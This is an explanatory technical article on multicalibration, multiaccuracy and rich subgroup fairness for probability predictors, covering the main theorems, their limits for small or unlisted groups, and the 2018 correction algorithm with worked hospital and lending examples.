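# Multicalibration and Fairness Across Many Subgroups: What Is Proved and What Has Been Tested

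## Calibration, groups and the errors that averages hide

Multicalibration is a standard of accuracy for models that predict probabilities about people, such as the chance that a patient will fall ill or that a borrower will repay a loan. A model meets it when its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, at every level of predicted risk, within each of many groups that may overlap. The idea came out of research on algorithmic fairness in 2017. It addresses a weakness of older standards, which is that a model can be right on average over a whole population while its predictions are consistently too high or too low for some of the people in it.

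### Predictors and calibration

A predictor is a function p that takes the recorded facts about a person, X, and returns a number p(X) between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that some outcome happens (Y = 1) rather than not (Y = 0). Ideally p(X) would equal the person's true probability, but nobody can check that. A hospital can see whether a patient develops sepsis, but not whether the patient's chance of developing it was 12%. *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) points out that no two patients share exactly the same medical history and vital signs, so the probability can't be estimated by counting outcomes among identical patients. We can only measure averages over sets of people, and the standards described here differ mainly in which sets they cover.

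The least demanding choice is a single set, the whole population. Roth's draft textbook *Uncertain* calls the resulting condition marginal mean consistency, which requires the average prediction to equal the average outcome. This condition is so weak that a hospital where 30% of patients have a bad outcome can meet it by flipping a coin for each patient and predicting a risk of 0 for heads and 0.6 for tails.

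Calibration sorts people by the prediction they received. A predictor is calibrated if, for every value v that it returns,

E[Y | p(X) = v] = v.

Calibration means that among the people given a probability v, a fraction v have the outcome. The coin-flipping hospital's predictions are not calibrated, because 30% of the patients with a prediction of 0.6 have the outcome, and so do 30% of those with a prediction of 0.

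Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain the appeal of calibration using the decision whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose that carrying one on a dry day means a loss of 0.1, and being caught in the rain without one means a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would carry the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. Someone with only a calibrated forecast to go on should apply the same rule to the forecast, and can expect the average loss that it implies.

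Real predictors are never perfectly calibrated, so researchers need a measure of how far off they are. The usual one is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ_v Pr[p(X) = v] · |E[Y | p(X) = v] − v|.

This is the average gap between predicted and observed rates, with each predicted value weighted by how many people receive it. Suppose half of all patients get the score 0.10 and 12% of them have the outcome, while the other half get 0.50 and 44% of them do. The gaps are 0.02 and 0.06, and the ECE is 0.04. (Estimating such a number from a limited sample is harder than the formula suggests.)

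A predictor with a low ECE isn't necessarily useful. The hospital with a 30% overall rate could score every patient 0.30 and have an ECE of zero, but the scores wouldn't help its doctors tell which patients are at higher risk.

### One score, two errors

The weakness that matters most here shows up even when the scores do vary. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, uses the example of a hospital that decides by risk score which patients get a follow-up visit. Suppose 1,000 patients receive the score 0.30, and 300 of them go on to have the bad outcome. At this value the score is perfectly calibrated. Now split the same patients by some trait in their records:

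| | Patients | Cases predicted | Cases observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 60 | 80 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 240 | 220 | 27.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 30% |

The score is too low for group A and too high for everyone else, but the errors cancel in the total because group A has 20 more cases than the score predicts and the rest have 20 fewer. Noarov and Roth (2023) describe the general pattern, in which a predictor can systematically underestimate for one set of people and stay calibrated, provided it overestimates for the others.

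The same 20 patients amount to a 10-point error in group A but only a 2.5-point error among the other 800. The smaller a group is, the further off its scores can be before the error appears in the overall figures. If the hospital offers follow-up visits to patients who score 0.35 or higher, none of the 200 members of group A will be offered one, although their actual rate is 40%.

Checking a few large groups separately helps, but errors can still cancel out within each one. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender and a poor community in which most people are unlikely to repay a mortgage. The lender's algorithm distinguishes mainly between applicants elsewhere, where lending is more profitable, and gives everyone in the community the same low probability of repayment. If that probability equals the community's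 average repayment rate, the predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community, even though the lender turns down its creditworthy members.

### Fair to each race and each sex, unfair to their combinations

Averages can hide errors in yes-or-no decisions in the same way. The standard illustration is a toy example from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017). *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), by the same team, retells it with made-up races. In the later version, people are blue or green and male or female, with a quarter of the population in each combination. A classifier accepts blue men and green women and rejects everyone else.

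A classifier can accept half of all blue people, half of all green people, half of all men and half of all women, while accepting every blue man and no blue woman. If the outcome it predicts is a coin flip unrelated to race or sex, its error rates also match across these four broad groups but differ as much as possible across the combinations of race and sex. Kearns and colleagues named this pattern "fairness gerrymandering", and they stress that it can arise unintentionally.

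In real systems, high average accuracy has hidden much lower accuracy for some groups. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) describes the "Gender Shades" audit of three commercial face recognition systems, each roughly 90% accurate at detecting gender on a popular benchmark. The systems were less accurate for women than for men and for darker-skinned than for lighter-skinned people. These gaps compounded, so accuracy for dark-skinned women and light-skinned men differed by as much as 34%.

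### Why not correct each group separately?

The obvious remedy is for the hospital to raise group A's score to 0.40 and lower everyone else's to 0.275. Adjusting a trained model's predictions in this way is called post-processing. It usually uses labelled data held out from training, and it does not require access to the model's inner workings, so a hospital can do it to a score it bought from a vendor. The model as first trained is called the base model. It usually comes from empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary method of training, which picks the candidate model with the lowest average loss on the data.

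This kind of correction also makes the predictions more accurate. Roth proves that shifting a set of predictions by their average error Δ lowers the average squared error by exactly Δ². For group A the shift is 0.10, so the average squared error falls by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24.

Okoroafor notes that problems start when groups overlap or become too numerous to list. To illustrate overlap, suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients attend one clinic, and call them group B. Of these, 40 (20%) have the outcome. Fifty patients belong to both A and B, and 15 of them have the outcome. The hospital raises the scores in A to 0.40, then lowers the scores in B to 0.20, including those of the 50 shared patients. Of the 150 members of A still at 0.40, 65 (43%) have the outcome. The other 50 members of A now have a score of 0.20 but an outcome rate of 30%. Correcting B has undone the correction to A, and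 correcting the groups in the opposite order would leave B miscalibrated instead.

With two groups, A and B, it is easy to split the population into four cells (A only, B only, both, neither) and correct the predictions in each. But the number of cells doubles with every added trait. Twenty yes-or-no traits make more than a million cells, most of which will be empty in any hospital's records.

No one can demand accuracy for every conceivable group, either. Kearns and colleagues observe that any imperfect classifier would then count as unfair to the people it misclassified, a group nobody could have identified beforehand. A workable requirement covers a limited class of groups, each of which a simple rule can identify from the recorded features. The class might contain every group defined by a combination of up to four attributes, or every group that a small decision tree can describe.

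How much data such a class requires depends more on its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of its flexibility, than on the number of groups in it. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of people from which the class can pick out every possible subset. Groups of the form "older than c" have a VC dimension of only 1, even though there are infinitely many of them. A cutoff can include or exclude any one person, but no cutoff includes a 40-year-old and excludes a 60-year-old. Kearns and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, a sample proportional to the VC dimensions of the groups and of the classifiers, divided by ε², is enough to estimate every group's violation to within ε. This works because they weight each violation by the group's size, so tiny groups, for which there is little data, count for little.

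### Two proposals for a middle way

Two teams independently turned this into a definition of fairness in 2017 and published their work in 2018. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, at Stanford and the Weizmann Institute, introduced multicalibration. The other team was Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu, at the University of Pennsylvania and Microsoft Research.

Both aimed for a guarantee between group fairness and individual fairness. Group fairness compares a statistic, such as an error rate, across a few large groups. It is easy to check but guarantees almost nothing about how any one person will fare. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment. This is a much stronger protection, but applying it takes assumptions that are hard to justify, such as an agreed measure of similarity. Guarantees for a very large number of groups fall in between, and they come closer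 to individual fairness as the class of groups grows richer.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue for their version by imagining an auditor who arrives after the outcomes are known and points to a set of people who did better than predicted. These people may have been lucky, or the learning algorithm may have overlooked their potential. They propose that if an efficient procedure could have identified the set from the data available at the time, the predictions should have been right for it, whether or not race, sex or any other sensitive trait defines it. Kearns and colleagues, by contrast, build their groups from protected attributes only.

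### Three guarantees

In the formulas below, G is the class of groups, and g(X) is 1 for a member of group g and 0 for anyone else.

Multiaccuracy is the weakest guarantee. For every group, the average prediction must be close to the average outcome:

max over g in G of |E[g(X) · (p(X) − Y)]| ≤ ε.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defined this condition under another name, and Kim and colleagues developed it into a method for auditing and correcting existing models. The condition has limits. If everyone in a group has a 50% chance of the outcome, a predictor that assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest has the right average for the group, but it gives different predictions to people with the same chance.

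Multicalibration closes that gap by requiring the predictions to be right in every group at each predicted value:

max over g in G of Σ_v |E[g(X) · 1{p(X) = v} · (v − Y)]| ≤ ε.

The term 1{p(X) = v} is 1 for people who received the prediction v and 0 for others, so each summand measures the error among members of g with that score. Collina and colleagues give an equivalent reading: take the ECE inside the group and multiply it by the group's share of the population. (Other authors weight or sum the errors differently.)

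If the 1,000 patients are the whole population, group A's error multiplied by its share of the population is 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the figure for everyone else is 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02. The hospital's score therefore satisfies multicalibration for these two groups at ε = 0.02, even though it is off by 10 points for group A, a fifth of the patients. At the same ε, the score could be off by 40 points for a group that makes up a twentieth of the population, so interpreting a small ε requires knowing how small the groups of interest are.

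Rich subgroup fairness, the proposal of Kearns and colleagues, concerns a classifier D that makes yes-or-no decisions. Its usual form uses the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the classifier nevertheless marks as positive. Write FP for that rate in the population and FP(g) for the rate in group g. For every g in G, the condition is

Pr[g(X) = 1, Y = 0] · |FP − FP(g)| ≤ γ.

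In the blue-and-green example, the population's false positive rate is 50%. The rate for men is also 50%, so their violation is zero. Among blue men it is 100%, and blue men without the outcome make up an eighth of the population, so their violation is 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625. This violation is detected only if the class includes combinations of the four broad groups.

Each of the three conditions has to hold for the worst group in the class. A computer can check twenty groups one by one, but it cannot check every small decision tree. The theorems therefore usually assume a learning oracle, a subroutine that finds the best member of a class, or a good enough one, without listing the class. Okoroafor's version takes a list of people, each with a positive or negative weight, and returns the function in the class with the largest weighted sum. If the weights are prediction errors, that function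 picks out a group whose errors add up in one direction. Nobody has a perfect oracle for most interesting classes. In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues used a fast heuristic based on linear regression instead, and they acknowledge that this makes the guarantees heuristic too.

### Calibration and equal error rates

Multicalibration compares predictions with outcomes inside each group, whereas rich subgroup fairness compares a group's error rates with the population's. Researchers still dispute which comparison better captures fairness, partly because groups often have different base rates, meaning different shares of members with the outcome. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that among criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, scored by the COMPAS risk tool, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two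 years.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score can be calibrated within each group and also have equal averages across groups both for people with the outcome and for people without it. Chouldechova proved the counterpart for yes-or-no labels: if a "high-risk" label is correct equally often in two groups with different base rates, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same false negative rate (FNR, the share of people with the outcome whom the label misses), because with b for the base rate and PPV for the share of "high-risk" labels that prove correct,

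FPR = b/(1 − b) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

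## What the theorems promise about a multicalibrated predictor

These impossibility results don't rule out multicalibration, even across thousands of overlapping groups, because the true probabilities always satisfy it. A predictor that gave each person their true probability would be right on average, at every predicted value, in any group that the recorded features can pick out. But the true probabilities may follow a pattern too complicated to learn or compute, so it matters whether a simpler predictor can also be multicalibrated.

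### A multicalibrated predictor always exists

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that one can. They measure complexity by circuit size, which is the number of elementary logical operations in a computation. Suppose a circuit of size s can decide whether a person belongs to a given group, and every group in the class contains at least a share γ of the population. (This γ is unrelated to the tolerance in rich subgroup fairness.) Then, whatever the true probabilities are, there is a predictor of size

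O(s / (α⁴γ))

whose calibration error is at most α inside every group, setting aside up to a fraction α of each group's members. The O means "up to a constant factor". Neither the complexity of the true probabilities nor the number of groups appears in the bound.

The proof builds the predictor by repeated correction, starting from a guess such as 0.5 for everyone. Whenever the predictions for people in some group with the same score are off by more than α on average, it shifts them to match those people's outcome rate. As the previous section explained, a shift of Δ lowers their average squared error by Δ², which here is at least α². The definition ignores very small sets of people with the same score, so the people whose predictions shift make up at least roughly α²γ of the population. Each correction therefore lowers the overall squared error by about α⁴γ or more. Squared error can't fall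 below zero, so the process stops after at most about 1/(α⁴γ) corrections, each of which adds one membership check to the circuit.

This also resolves the problem of overlapping groups. A later correction can still spoil an earlier one, but every correction brings the predictions closer to the truth overall, so the corrections must eventually stop.

The bound allows many corrections. For an error of 10 percentage points in groups that make up at least a tenth of the population, 1/(α⁴γ) is 100,000. Halving both the error and the minimum group size raises it to 3.2 million. These are worst-case limits, and the theorem does not imply that a real hospital would need nearly that many corrections.

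### Why the correction does not cost accuracy

The same argument shows that multicalibration doesn't conflict with accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that for any collection of predictors, there is a multicalibrated predictor nearly as accurate as the best of them, with an average squared distance from the true probabilities that is larger by less than 6α. The collection can be a single trained model, so post-processing a model to make it multicalibrated loses almost no accuracy. They also show that if post-processing changes the model's predictions a lot, it improves them.

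Because of the 6α allowance, the bound is informative only when α is below about 0.04, since predicting 0.5 for everyone already keeps the average squared distance from the truth at or below 0.25.

Many other fairness constraints do reduce accuracy, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate why with a weather forecast. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in A and on two in B. The forecasts matched how often it rained in each city, but the sunny days had a forecast of 80% in A and 20% in B. This violates any rule that requires equal average predictions for the sunny days in both cities. Predicting 50% everywhere would satisfy the rule, but it would raise the average squared error from 0.16 to 0.25.

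When base rates differ, the true probabilities themselves usually violate such a rule, so enforcing it means moving predictions away from them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that this can be worth doing, for instance when past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries and so its ability to repay loans. They also give an example where it isn't, a genetic test for Tay-Sachs disease, which is rare in general but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering the predicted risk for Ashkenazi customers to even out error rates would help nobody.

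The no-loss guarantee applies to squared error over the population. A hospital that corrects its scores using a small sample may fit noise and make the scores worse.

### Predictions that no test in a class can refute

One can also use a predictor to simulate each patient's outcome by tossing a coin weighted by the predicted probability. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask whether anyone could tell the simulated records from the real ones. They imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives a patient's file with either the real outcome or a simulated one, and applies a test that returns yes or no. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if, for every test in the class, the probability of a yes differs by at most ε between real and simulated files.

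The hospital in the previous section gave all 1,000 patients a score of 0.30. Suppose the test returns yes when a patient belongs to group A and has the bad outcome. It returns yes for 80 of the 1,000 real files and, on average, for 60 of the 1,000 simulated ones. The difference between these rates is 0.02, which equals group A's calibration error multiplied by its share of the population.

The two numbers match for a simple reason. Real and simulated files differ only in the outcome, so a test can separate them only through patients for whom changing the outcome would change the answer. Those patients form a group, and the gap between the two probabilities is the group's average prediction error multiplied by its size. (If the answer can flip in either direction, there are two such groups.) Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, write the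 condition this way:

max over a of |E[a(X, p(X)) · (p(X) − Y)]| ≤ ε,

where a(x, v) ranges over a family of functions with values between −1 and 1.

The guarantee depends on what information can be used to distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the predictor's probabilities. If the tests use only each patient's file and outcome, indistinguishability is equivalent to multiaccuracy. If they also use each patient's prediction, they can examine one score at a time, and indistinguishability is equivalent to multicalibration. In both cases, the groups covered by the guarantee are about as complex as the tests.

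A more powerful board might query the program about patients who aren't in the archive, or read its code. Dwork and colleagues construct predictors that pass these audits too, but they are far larger. Under plausible assumptions about computational hardness, their size can't be polynomial in the complexity of the tests and 1/ε. Dwork and colleagues conclude that courts that use risk tools should let auditors query them, because queries can catch failures that a record of past predictions won't reveal.

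All of this applies to one file at a time. A board with a thousand files would easily notice that the simulator produces too few bad outcomes in group A. To cover a board with m files, Dwork and colleagues' argument requires a gap of at most ε/m on each file.

### One predictor for many decisions

Squared error is one of many loss functions, which assign a penalty to each combination of action and outcome. The best model for one loss can be a poor choice for another. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, describe a population in which a person with measurements x₁ and x₂ has the outcome with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The slope of the best straight line for separating likely from unlikely cases changes with the relative penalties for false alarms and missed cases. A linear classifier trained for one set of penalties can't be adapted to another by recalibrating its scores,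 because recalibration doesn't change the direction of the line.

The proposal is to train one predictor that serves every loss function in a family. Let C be a benchmark class of decision rules, such as all linear rules or all small trees. A predictor p is an omnipredictor for C if, for each loss function in the family, there is a simple function k such that acting on k(p(X)) gives an average loss at most δ higher than that of the best rule in C for that loss function. To choose an action for a person, k uses only that person's prediction, so a new loss function from the family requires no new data or retraining. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) calls this kind of post-processing "local".

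They prove that a predictor multicalibrated for C is an omnipredictor for C, for all convex losses that meet a mild smoothness condition. Roughly, the condition is that a small change in the action changes the loss only a little. Here C may contain real-valued functions, with the original yes-or-no groups as a special case.

The function k is what one would use if the predictions were true probabilities. Suppose an unnecessary intervention costs c₀ and a missed case costs c₁. For a patient with probability p, intervening costs (1 − p)·c₀ on average and doing nothing costs p·c₁. So the hospital should intervene when

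p ≥ c₀ / (c₀ + c₁).

Now let the hospital make two decisions about the same 1,000 patients. The first is whether to phone them, where a needless call costs 1 and a missed case costs 4, which gives a threshold of 0.20. The other is whether to send a nurse, where a needless visit costs 7 and a missed case costs 13, for a threshold of 0.35. The benchmark class contains four rules:

| Rule | Needless interventions | Missed cases | Total cost, phone call | Total cost, nurse visit |
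|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 300 | 1,200 | 3,900 |
| Group A only | 120 | 220 | 1,000 | 3,700 |
| Everyone else only | 580 | 80 | 900 | 5,100 |
| Everybody | 700 | 0 | 700 | 4,900 |

The uncorrected score of 0.30 is above 0.20, so the hospital phones everybody, which is the best rule for calls. But 0.30 is below 0.35, so the hospital visits nobody and pays 3,900, when visiting only group A would have cost 3,700. Although the score is perfectly calibrated overall, using it to decide visits costs more than using a rule based on a single trait. With the corrected scores of 0.40 for group A and 0.275 for everyone else, the same two thresholds give the best rule for each decision.

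The general proof compares any benchmark rule with a single fixed action among people who share one predicted value. Multicalibration means that the rule's output has almost no correlation with the outcome among these people, so its average is nearly the same for those who turn out to have the outcome as for those who don't. Because the loss is convex, replacing the rule's varied actions with their average within each of these two sets can't raise the expected loss. The two averages are nearly equal, so by the smoothness condition, replacing both with one action adds very little loss. No single action has a lower expected loss than k applied to these people's outcome rate, which is the value the predictor gives.

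The theorem also covers weighted sums of a small number of functions in C. It extends to individual subpopulations if C includes each benchmark rule restricted to each subpopulation. The hospital can then use different losses for different age groups and still match the best rule for each.

However, the guarantee compares the predictor only with the functions in C, not with the best possible rule, so it is weak if those functions perform poorly. Gopalan and colleagues show by counterexample that the result fails for non-convex losses, and also when the competitors are yes-or-no rules made by applying cutoffs to the functions in C. The loss must also be an average over individual cases, which excludes some common performance measures, such as the F-score.

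### Populations the model was not trained on

A hospital may want to use its score to estimate how many bad outcomes to expect at another hospital, whose patients differ from its own. In the standard method, propensity score reweighting, an analyst estimates how much more or less common each kind of patient is at the second hospital, then weights the first hospital's records accordingly. The analyst has to repeat this for every new hospital.

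Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) show in *Universal adaptability* that one predictor can replace all of these separate analyses. The analyst trains it only once, on the first hospital's data, and then averages its predictions over the new hospital's patients. This requires no outcomes from the new hospital.

The reason takes only a line of algebra. Let w(x) be the ratio of how common patients with record x are in the new population (the target) to how common they are in the old one (the source). Averaging over the target is the same as taking a w-weighted average over the source, so the error of the estimate is

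E_source[w(X) · (Y − p(X))].

The error is the multiaccuracy expression from the previous section, with the weight w in place of group membership, so it is at most the tolerance if the class contains w. Multiaccuracy is therefore enough to estimate an average, though the paper calls this condition "multicalibration". Under full multicalibration, the argument applies separately at each predicted value, so the scores also stay calibrated in the new population.

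Suppose group A makes up 60% of patients at the second hospital instead of 20%. The uncorrected score predicts a 30% rate of bad outcomes. The actual rate is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 27.5% = 35%, which the corrected scores give exactly. The weight is 3 for members of A and 0.5 for everyone else, so it is a combination of the two groups for which the hospital corrected its scores.

In practice nobody knows which populations the predictor will be used on, so the guarantee compares its error with that of reweighting. A predictor is "universally adaptable" for a class of propensity models if, on every target population, its error is at most β more than that of reweighting with the best-fitting model in the class. If no model in the class describes the shift well, both methods can be badly wrong. *HappyMap* (2023) restates the favourable case, in which the true weights belong to the class and the estimate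 is sure to be good. It also extends the approach from averages to prediction and uncertainty estimates.

The algebra also assumes that patients with the same record have the same chance of the outcome in both places. If the second hospital treats sepsis earlier, that assumption is false, and the problem can't be detected from its unlabelled records. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that changes of this kind are especially common in tabular data, where important variables are often missing. For such cases, it guarantees a predictor that no adjustment of its scores could improve much in the new population. But the groups must then depend on the outcome as well as the features, and the class must contain the full ratio between the old and new populations. This is a strong assumption when no outcomes are available from the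 new population.

### Other versions of the definition

Researchers use the word "multicalibration" for several conditions, and the differences affect who is protected.

The most consequential choice is how to treat group size. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply the same error bound inside every group above the minimum share γ. The formula in the previous section multiplies the error by the group's size and needs no minimum. Converting between the two is easy, because a bound of α on the error inside a group with share γ corresponds to a bound of about αγ on the size-weighted error. Weighting by size makes the theorems simpler. For example, for tests implemented by circuits of size s, *Outcome Indistinguishability* gives a predictor of size O(s/ε²), with no γ in the bound.

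Another choice is whether the worst group may change from one predicted value to the next. The usual definition uses the same group for every value. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, study a stronger condition, "strict multicalibration", which takes the worst group's error at each value and then averages over the values. A closely related condition is called swap multicalibration. They show that the usual and strict conditions differ with an example that can be pictured as 10,000 people in 100 rows of 100. Everyone in row k gets the score k/100, and the first k people in the row have the outcome. The class contains one group for each row, made up of the people in that row who have the outcome.

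In row 50, a group of 50 people all have the outcome but get a score of 0.50. They are only 0.5% of the population, so their size-weighted error is 0.0025, and no other group's is larger. By the usual definition, this predictor is nearly perfect. But almost every row contains a group in the class whose scores are wrong, and the strict error is about one third on Dwork and colleagues' scale. Rounding predictions to a few values turns ordinary multicalibration into the strict kind, but it multiplies the error by the number of values and adds some rounding error.

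Weaker conditions are attractive because they are cheaper to achieve. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, define a ladder of them that starts at multiaccuracy. The next rung, degree 2, adds the requirement that for every group

E[g(X) · p(X) · (Y − p(X))] ≈ 0.

This one extra condition rules out overconfidence. It requires the group averages of p² and p·p* to be about equal, where p is the predicted probability and p* the true one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of p² can then be no larger than the average of p*², up to the tolerance. The predictor from the previous section that gives scores of 1 and 0 to people who all have a 50% chance satisfies multiaccuracy, but its average p² is 0.5 while the average p*² is 0.25, so it fails at degree 2. Degree 2 is also enough for the predictor to match the squared error of the best function in the class.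 Using degree 2 instead of full multicalibration reduces the data needed most when there are many possible outcomes instead of two, because the data needed for full multicalibration then grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, study a different compromise, with predictions that are calibrated over the whole population and right on average in each group. Learning such a predictor can take less data than full multicalibration, but its scores may not be calibrated within each group. For example, suppose two equally large wards each have half their patients scored 0.2 and half scored 0.8. The actual rates for those scores are 30% and 70% in the first ward, and 10% and 90% in the second. Overall the scores are perfectly calibrated, and both wards have the right average of 50%. But within each ward every score is off by 10 points,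 and a hospital that intervenes at 0.25 would skip patients in the first ward whose risk is 30%.

This weaker condition is still enough for omniprediction if the groups are chosen with the losses in mind. In the simulator, where outcomes follow the predicted probabilities, acting on the predictions is the best policy by construction. Overall calibration ensures that this policy has about the same expected loss in reality as in the simulation. Multiaccuracy does the same for each benchmark rule, provided the class includes, as a weight, the difference between the rule's loss when the outcome happens and its loss when it doesn't. So the policy does at least as well as the benchmarks in reality too, up to a small error. These weights depend on the losses, so one has to know roughly which losses will matter. By contrast, the original theorem requires only multicalibration over C.

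Researchers have also extended multicalibration beyond probabilities. For a predicted 90% quantile of length of stay, for example, it requires that in every group, 90% of the patients given the value q stay no longer than q days. This does not work for every quantity on its own. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with variance. Half of a population always has the outcome 1 and the other half always has the outcome 2. The variance within each half is zero, so zero is the right prediction for everyone, but the variance of the whole population is 1/4. No prediction of variance alone can be right for each half and for the whole. Predicting the mean alongside the variance solves the problem, because the two halves then receive different predictions and are no longer pooled. The same approach works for the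 average size of extreme losses, which has to be predicted together with a quantile.

### What a small group receives

Suppose a predictor has a size-weighted multicalibration error of 0.01, which sounds excellent. For a group that holds 0.5% of the population, the only thing this implies about the group's own calibration error is that it is at most

0.01 / 0.005 = 2.

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The predictor could assign zero risk to every member of the group when all of them will have the outcome, and still have a multicalibration error of 0.01.

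Rich subgroup fairness has a slightly worse version of the same weakness, because only the group's members without the outcome count towards its weight. If these members are 80% of the small group, the weight is 0.004, and a tolerance of 0.01 allows a gap of 2.5 in false positive rates. The table gives the bounds for larger groups under the same assumptions.

| Group's share of the population | Bound on its own calibration error | Bound on its false positive gap |
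|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 1 (empty) | 1.25 (empty) |
| 0.5% | 2 (empty) | 2.5 (empty) |

Even at 5% the protection is thin. If the false positive rate is 10% in the population, it could be 35% in the group.

Guaranteeing the 0.5% group an error of at most 5 points requires a size-weighted error of at most 0.00025, which is 40 times smaller than the 0.01 tolerance. The version with a minimum group size, γ, either excludes this group or needs γ to be 0.005. With γ at 0.005 and α at 0.05, the bound on the predictor's size, 1/(α⁴γ), is 32 million membership checks. The transfer theorem has the same problem with small groups. A new clinic that serves only this group corresponds to a weight of 200, so a tolerance of 0.01 again becomes an error bound of 2.

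These are limits on what the theorems guarantee. A given predictor may still do very well for a small group, but one has to check that directly, and small groups have the least data for checking.

### Outside the guarantees

Predictions can be arbitrarily bad for a group that isn't in the class, even if the group is large and easy to describe. Suppose that blue men, blue women, green men and green women are each a quarter of the population, and that all the blue men and green women have the outcome and nobody else does. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 is perfectly multicalibrated for blue people, green people, men and women, but it is off by 50 percentage points for each of the four combinations.

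The theorems also do not guarantee that any one person's score is close to that person's true probability. *Outcome Indistinguishability* describes a world in which half the population is certain to have the outcome and the other half certain not to, but no efficient computation can tell the halves apart. Predicting 0.5 for everyone passes every efficient test in that world but is wrong by 0.5 for every individual. The limitation can also come from the data a hospital or lender records. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that if a lender knows only whether its applicants come from a particular community, no method can pick out the creditworthy ones.

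Y in these formulas is the recorded outcome. A multicalibrated predictor of sepsis is therefore calibrated to diagnoses, so if doctors miss more cases in one group than in another, it will underestimate how many people in that group have sepsis.

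## How such predictors are built and what they cost in computation and data

The proof that a multicalibrated predictor exists also gives a method for building one, but the method assumes that the true outcome rate of any set of people is available. A hospital, for example, has only a sample of records, and it may care about more groups than it can check one at a time. Much of the research since 2018 has been on reducing the data and computing time needed to build these predictors.

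### The 2018 algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start from a score of 0.5 for everyone, or from an existing model's scores. They fix a tolerance α, a grid width λ and a minimum group share γ, and then repeat these steps:

1. Sort people by score into intervals of width λ, such as 0.30 to 0.35.
2. For each group and each interval, compare the average score of the group's members in that interval with their outcome rate. Skip the pair if it contains less than a share αλ of the group.
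3. If the gap is larger than α, shift those people's scores by the gap and carry on with the new scores.
4. When no pair is off by more than α, give everyone in an interval that interval's average score, and stop.

Take the 1,000 patients from the first section, all with a score of 0.30. Group A has 200 members and 80 cases. Group B, the patients of one clinic, has 200 members and 40 cases. Fifty patients, with 15 cases among them, belong to both. With α = 0.03 and λ = 0.05, the algorithm makes four corrections:

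| Pair corrected | Patients | Cases | Old score | New score | Fall in average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A at 0.30 | 200 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.0020 |
| Group B at 0.30 | 150 | 25 | 0.30 | 0.167 | 0.0027 |
| Group B at 0.40 | 50 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.0005 |
| Group A at 0.40 | 150 | 65 | 0.40 | 0.433 | 0.0002 |

Here the algorithm corrects B's patients one score at a time, whereas in the first section, lowering the scores of everyone in B undid the correction to A. The 50 patients in both groups already have a different score from the rest of B, so the algorithm treats them separately even though no one listed the four combinations of A and B. Of the 650 patients in neither group, 195 are cases, exactly 30%, and this group keeps its original score.

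The last column shows the squared error falling steadily, which, as the previous section explained, forces the process to stop. Raising the scores of 200 patients by 0.10 lowers the average squared error by 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002, from 0.210 to 0.208. In a large population with the same proportions, the smallest possible correction closes a gap of 0.03 in a pair that makes up αλγ = 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0003 of the population. That lowers the error by 0.03² × 0.0003, or 0.00000027, so a starting error of 0.21 allows at most about 780,000 corrections. When λ equals α, the same reasoning gives the general limit of 1/(α⁴γ).

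### Searching the same data repeatedly

The example so far has treated the 1,000 patients as the whole population. If they are only a sample, some of the gaps the algorithm finds will be due to chance. Suppose a predictor is perfectly calibrated, and a hospital checks 200 separate combinations of group and score, each with 100 patients and a true rate of 30%. Chance typically moves the observed rate in a combination by about 4.6 percentage points, but the worst of the 200 will usually be off by about 13 points. An algorithm that looks for the largest gaps will find that combination and change scores that were already right.

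When the list of comparisons is fixed in advance, the sample has to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length. Multiaccuracy has a fixed list, since the sets to check are the groups themselves. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that about log|G|/(α²γ) labelled examples are enough for it, where |G| is the number of groups.

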